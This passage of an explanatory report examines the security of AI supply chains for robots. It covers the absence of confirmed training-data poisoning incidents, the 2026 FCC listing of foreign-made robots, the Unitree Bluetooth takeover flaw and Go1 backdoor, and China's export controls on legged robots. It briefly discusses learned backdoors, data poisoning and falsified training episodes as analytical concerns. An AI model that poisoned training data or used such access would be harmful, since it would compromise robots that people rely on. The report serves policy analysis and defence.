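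Plexal and GCSCC list five notable incidents in AI supply chains between 2018 and 2025, none of which involved poisoned training data causing harm in infrastructure. They include malware at a chip manufacturer, malicious code in a SolarWinds software update, and a fake component for PyTorch, a software library widely used to train neural networks. The PyTorch incident is the closest to robot training, but the attackers stole information from developers' computers and did not poison a dataset. The white paper's case study of backdoors describes possible routes of attack and names no victim. The prices that NSA and its partners give for poisoning web data come from research, not from an attack on a utility.

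This is weak evidence that no such case has happened. Plexal and GCSCC chose examples to illustrate different kinds of attack and did not search incident records systematically, so their list could omit a confirmed case. A case could also go unrecognised. If a traffic model started counting trucks as cars, the authority might simply report fewer trucks. If an inspection robot missed a leak, investigators might blame the lighting. To find out whether training data was responsible, they would need the images, the model's outputs, the exact version of the model and the training records, which the vendor might not have kept.

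## Governments restrict robots by country of origin, 2026

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of most foreign-made mobile robots from the American market, unless the Department of War (the defence department) exempts them. Four months later China announced that it would require export licences for certain legged robots and for software that collects robot data and trains models on it. Both governments cited national security. The American rule depends on where a company builds a robot and buys its parts, which officials can check far more easily than the data used to train the robot's control policy.

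### The listing and its stated reasons

Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot get it. The law requires the FCC to add equipment to the list once national security agencies determine that it poses an unacceptable risk. A group of agencies convened by the White House sent such a determination on robots on 27 July, and the FCC listed "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" the next day.

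In its public notice, the FCC (2026) cites two risks from the determination: a supply-chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national security, and a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure. The determination warns that attackers could use a robot's network connection to manipulate its data and movements, and that hostile actors could use the data robots collect to spy on Americans or could take control of the robots remotely. The passages the FCC quotes concern data leaving a robot and commands reaching it, and none mentions training data.

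The restriction applies only to new models. According to a fact sheet the FCC (2026) issued the same day, companies can continue importing and selling models that are already authorised, and owners can keep using their robots. The listing does not affect federal government purchases.

### What the Unitree flaws are evidence of

*FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, summarises three security failures cited in the determination. The first is a flaw that, in early 2026, gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including their cameras, microphones and maps of people's homes. The second is a flaw in robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and four-legged robots. The third is a possible pre-installed backdoor in foreign four-legged robots, apparently one that researchers found in Unitree's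 older Go1.

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes the second case. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a weakness in the Bluetooth connection used to set up Wi-Fi. The weakness gave an attacker within range complete control of four Unitree models, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. They contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. After they published the flaw in September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers.

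The Go1 "backdoor" was a hidden way into the robot's software, unlike the learned backdoors in earlier sections. The 2026 survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* describes it as allowing remote surveillance without a login. The survey also cites a report that Unitree's G1 humanoid regularly sent joint readings and audio to remote servers. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that he had found undisclosed data transfers from Unitree robots to servers in China.

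These cases are good evidence that some robots on sale were badly insecure, but weaker evidence that the country of manufacture was the reason. Makris could not tell whether Unitree had introduced the flaws on purpose or through carelessness. Mayoral-Vilches explains that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are cheap and easy to buy, so other makers' robots may have similar flaws that fewer people have looked for. Paganini (2026), in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, notes that the FCC names no confirmed campaign against robots in use.

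None of the three cases involves poisoned training data, but an attacker with complete control of a robot could replace its policy or falsify the episodes it records for the next round of training. This is an inference from the access the Unitree flaw gave. The demonstration that Makris and Finisterre published only restarted the robot.

### A definition that names model weights but counts parts

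The determination defines an advanced robotic device as one that can move around on the ground and works at a distance from its operator. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station, and has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second and controlling software. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, another law firm's summary, quotes the full text, which includes model weights in that software whether they run on the robot or a remote computer.

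The definition covers humanoids, four-legged inspection robots and robot vacuum cleaners, but not fixed industrial arms, drones, road vehicles or medical robots. It would therefore exclude the FANUC arm that dropped screws in the poisoning experiment by Zhang and colleagues. It would also exclude the stationary arms in most of the other physical poisoning tests, but would include an arm on a self-driving base.

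The weights help to decide whether a machine is an advanced robotic device, but they have no bearing on whether it is foreign. For that, the determination borrows a test from the rules on government purchasing. A robot is domestic if its manufacturer builds it in the United States and

$$
\frac{\text{cost of US-made components}}{\text{cost of all components}} > 0.65 .
$$

The threshold rises in 2029, to 75% according to Steptoe and to 70% according to K&L Gates. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) also gives 75%, citing the purchasing regulation. A robot built in the United States from $10,000 worth of parts, $6,800 of them American, would pass the test in 2028. The same design would count as foreign in 2029 under either figure, even if its software had not changed.

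Sidley points out that foreign design and development do not make a robot foreign under this test. They matter only if the maker needs an exemption. The exemption application must give the country of origin of the components, design, software and firmware, and name whoever is responsible for software updates. Steptoe's list of required information does not include training data. A maker could presumably answer the software question by naming the country where it trained the policy, without saying where the recordings came from.

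Applicants must also present a plan to start or expand manufacturing in the United States. K&L Gates sees the process as more like a manufacturing commitment than a technical security audit. According to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*, the first two exemptions went in September to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robot lawn mowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. The exemptions have no end date, but they depend on each company keeping to its manufacturing plan and on further vetting of its products.

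Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more conditional approvals by late October, one for a South Korean company and four for American companies. The American companies presumably needed approval because they build their robots abroad or use too many foreign parts.

### Origin as a stand-in for data provenance

The origin test has little to do with training data, as two hypothetical robots show. The conclusions about them are inferences from the definition, not FCC rulings.

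Suppose a company assembles a humanoid in Ohio, with 80% of its components by cost from the United States. It trains the policy on household footage from India and episodes from a data-collection centre in China. The robot counts as US-made, so the company needs no exemption. Somebody could have poisoned the recordings, or the recordings could tie each chore to the look of the rooms where it was filmed. The listing would give nobody a reason to check for either problem.

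A second company trains its control policy in California. It employs the operators, records who made each training episode and stores hashes of the files, but it installs the policy on a humanoid body from a Chinese factory. Because the robot is foreign-produced, a new model of the robot needs an exemption however good the company's data records are.

The second result makes more sense if the worry is remote access. The maker of the body may also write the firmware that runs the motors, cameras and radio, and may keep a way to update it. Even flawless training data offers no protection if someone else can take over the machine. The place of manufacture gives some indication of who has that access, but only a rough one because, as Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* notes, the test ignores the company's nationality. The listing may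 therefore cover an American firm that manufactures abroad and miss a foreign-owned firm with an American factory.

Software updates are another gap in the restrictions. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows authorised robots, until at least 1 January 2029, to receive software and firmware updates that reduce harm to American consumers. The waiver is reasonable because the listing would otherwise have blocked repairs to flaws like Unitree's.

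The waiver could also cover a new control policy. One that made a robot fall less often would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether one that taught it to do laundry would. The waiver sets no conditions on training data, so either policy could come from a foreign developer and be trained on data that nobody in the United States has examined. An American buyer could therefore receive a newly trained Chinese policy for an old model of robot, but could not buy a new model from the same factory without an exemption.

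Rules can also target software by its supplier. Sidley compares the listing with the Commerce Department's rule on connected cars, which restricts vehicles with certain links to China or Russia and applies to software from the 2027 model year. A similar rule for robots might stop an American manufacturer from installing a policy that a Chinese company trained. It would probably not stop an American developer from training on a public Chinese dataset, since the developer would be the software's supplier.

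The country where an episode was recorded would be a poor test of whether the data is trustworthy. Signed files and a list of operators from a laboratory in Shanghai are better evidence than an anonymous account in Texas, which an attacker could open from anywhere. Excluding foreign recordings could also reduce the variety of rooms in a dataset, and training on more varied homes helped π0.5 work in unfamiliar ones.

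A proposal that the FCC issued on 22 July comes closer to addressing training data. According to K&L Gates, it would require companies to disclose bills of materials for hardware and software. If the final rule required the software list to include datasets and base models, owners could use it to trace poisoned data. If the list covered only ordinary code, it would help with flaws like the Bluetooth one but still omit training data.

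### Data centres and export licences in China

China's state-owned data-collection centres can supply more than video. Because their operators move actual robots, an episode can include joint readings and commands.

A centre with regular staff could keep better records than a website that relies on volunteers, because it knows who operated each robot and when. But if one institution records, labels and stores the data, a dishonest insider may find it easier to alter the recordings, labels and stored copies consistently. A developer in China or elsewhere would need the centre's records to check whether the episodes had been altered, and the centre's state ownership isn't evidence either way.

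On 30 November, China's commerce ministry and customs agency announced export controls on legged robots, which take effect on 29 December 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduces the announcement in *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制* (2026). A walking robot needs an export licence if it meets any one of several conditions, which include weighing at least 80 kilograms with its battery, working in temperatures of 55°C or −30°C, having radio or satellite communications, moving at 20 kilometres an hour and climbing 30 centimetres. Robots that combine wheels and legs have higher thresholds for movement.

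Press reports disagree on whether China's export rules cover two-legged humanoids. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg story, describes the rules as curbing exports of advanced humanoids, including two-legged ones. HeadTopics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* reports that finished two-legged humanoids appear to be broadly exempt.

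The announcement supports the second account for the robots themselves. It excludes one-legged and two-legged robots unless someone could assemble them into a controlled machine, and Lianhe Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制* reports the same exclusion. The software controls are broader, because they apply to every type of legged robot and the announcement defines a legged robot as one that moves on one or more legs:

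| Export | Four-legged robot that meets a condition | Ordinary two-legged humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finished robot | Licence | Generally no licence |
| Data-collection and model-training software designed for it | Licence | Licence |
| Operating system, simulator or cloud platform designed for it | Licence | Licence |

A Chinese company may therefore be able to ship a humanoid without a licence but need one for the software that records its demonstrations and trains its policy. It is unclear from the announcement whether a controlled operating system needs a licence when it is installed on an exempt humanoid. The announcement also controls ten kinds of technology, such as dexterous hands and task decision-making, but exempts movement-control technology for basic research.

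China's export controls list systems for collecting data and training models, but not recorded episodes or trained weights. Officials may or may not treat a trained policy as movement-control technology, which is restricted, so exporters will probably have to ask. If datasets remain outside the controls, a foreign developer could still get Chinese recordings but have trouble getting the software that produced them. The controls require licences rather than ban exports, and the ministry has promised to approve compliant applications.

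### Security and protectionism

The American case for restricting foreign robots concerns dependence on foreign suppliers as well as hacking. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* argues that the government acted before foreign robots became as deeply embedded in homes and factories as foreign equipment had become in telephone networks. Chinese companies supplied 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times. SecurityWeek cites an estimate that about 15,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in 2025. Because the market is still small, restrictions now disrupt far fewer users than they would in ten years.

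China's new licences partly support the worry about dependence, since they let Beijing hold up supplies of important robots, joints and software. But they came four months after the FCC listing, and The Straits Times calls them a tit-for-tat move. Each government can now cite the other's restrictions to justify its own.

Beijing says it is controlling these items because they can be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, also reports the ministry's claim that the controls follow international practice and help China meet its international obligations. The conditions on heat, range and radio fit the stated uses fairly well, but it is less clear why reconnaissance would require a licence for the training software of an exempt humanoid. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown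 University, told Bloomberg that China is systematically controlling technologies in which its companies play a key role, which would better explain the software controls.

Chan (2026) reported in *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* that China accused the United States of protectionism as soon as the FCC acted. In *准入式贸易管控*, an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 蒋, 熊 and 叶 (2026) argue that the listing turns equipment authorisation into a barrier to the whole American commercial market. They expect it to do much more harm than ordinary trade controls would to companies that depend on that market and update their products often.

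The details of the listing partly support that charge. It covers Swedish lawn mowers as well as Chinese humanoids, exemptions require a plan for American factories, and existing models stay on sale regardless of their flaws. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the listing and acknowledges that it serves as industrial policy. The Unitree flaws are still real, but a government that cared only about them could have required security tests of every robot, including American ones.

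Industrial robots may also face restrictions. On 28 October, President Trump found that imports of robotics and industrial machinery threaten national security. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that the finding covers a much broader range of products than the FCC listing, including parts. It should therefore include the fixed arms that the FCC left out, though the government has not yet identified the customs codes. Trump imposed no tariffs, but he ordered talks with trading partners and a report within 180 days (by about 26 April 2027). Tariffs or quotas could follow.

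According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026), the Commerce Department's investigation also found that equipment from certain foreign entities poses particular cybersecurity risks because it handles and stores sensitive data. As with the FCC listing, the concern is that a robot might leak data. A tariff would make a foreign arm more expensive, but a factory could still fine-tune the arm's policy on any dataset.

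The restrictions may affect researchers sooner than factories. According to K&L Gates, the FCC has proposed letting a company import only 40 foreign robots for research and development without authorisation, down from 4,000. Chinese companies such as Unitree have sold thousands of humanoids to universities and other robot makers for research. If the FCC adopts the limit, American laboratories may have to record more of their demonstrations on other robots, or train on demonstrations that others recorded with Chinese robots.
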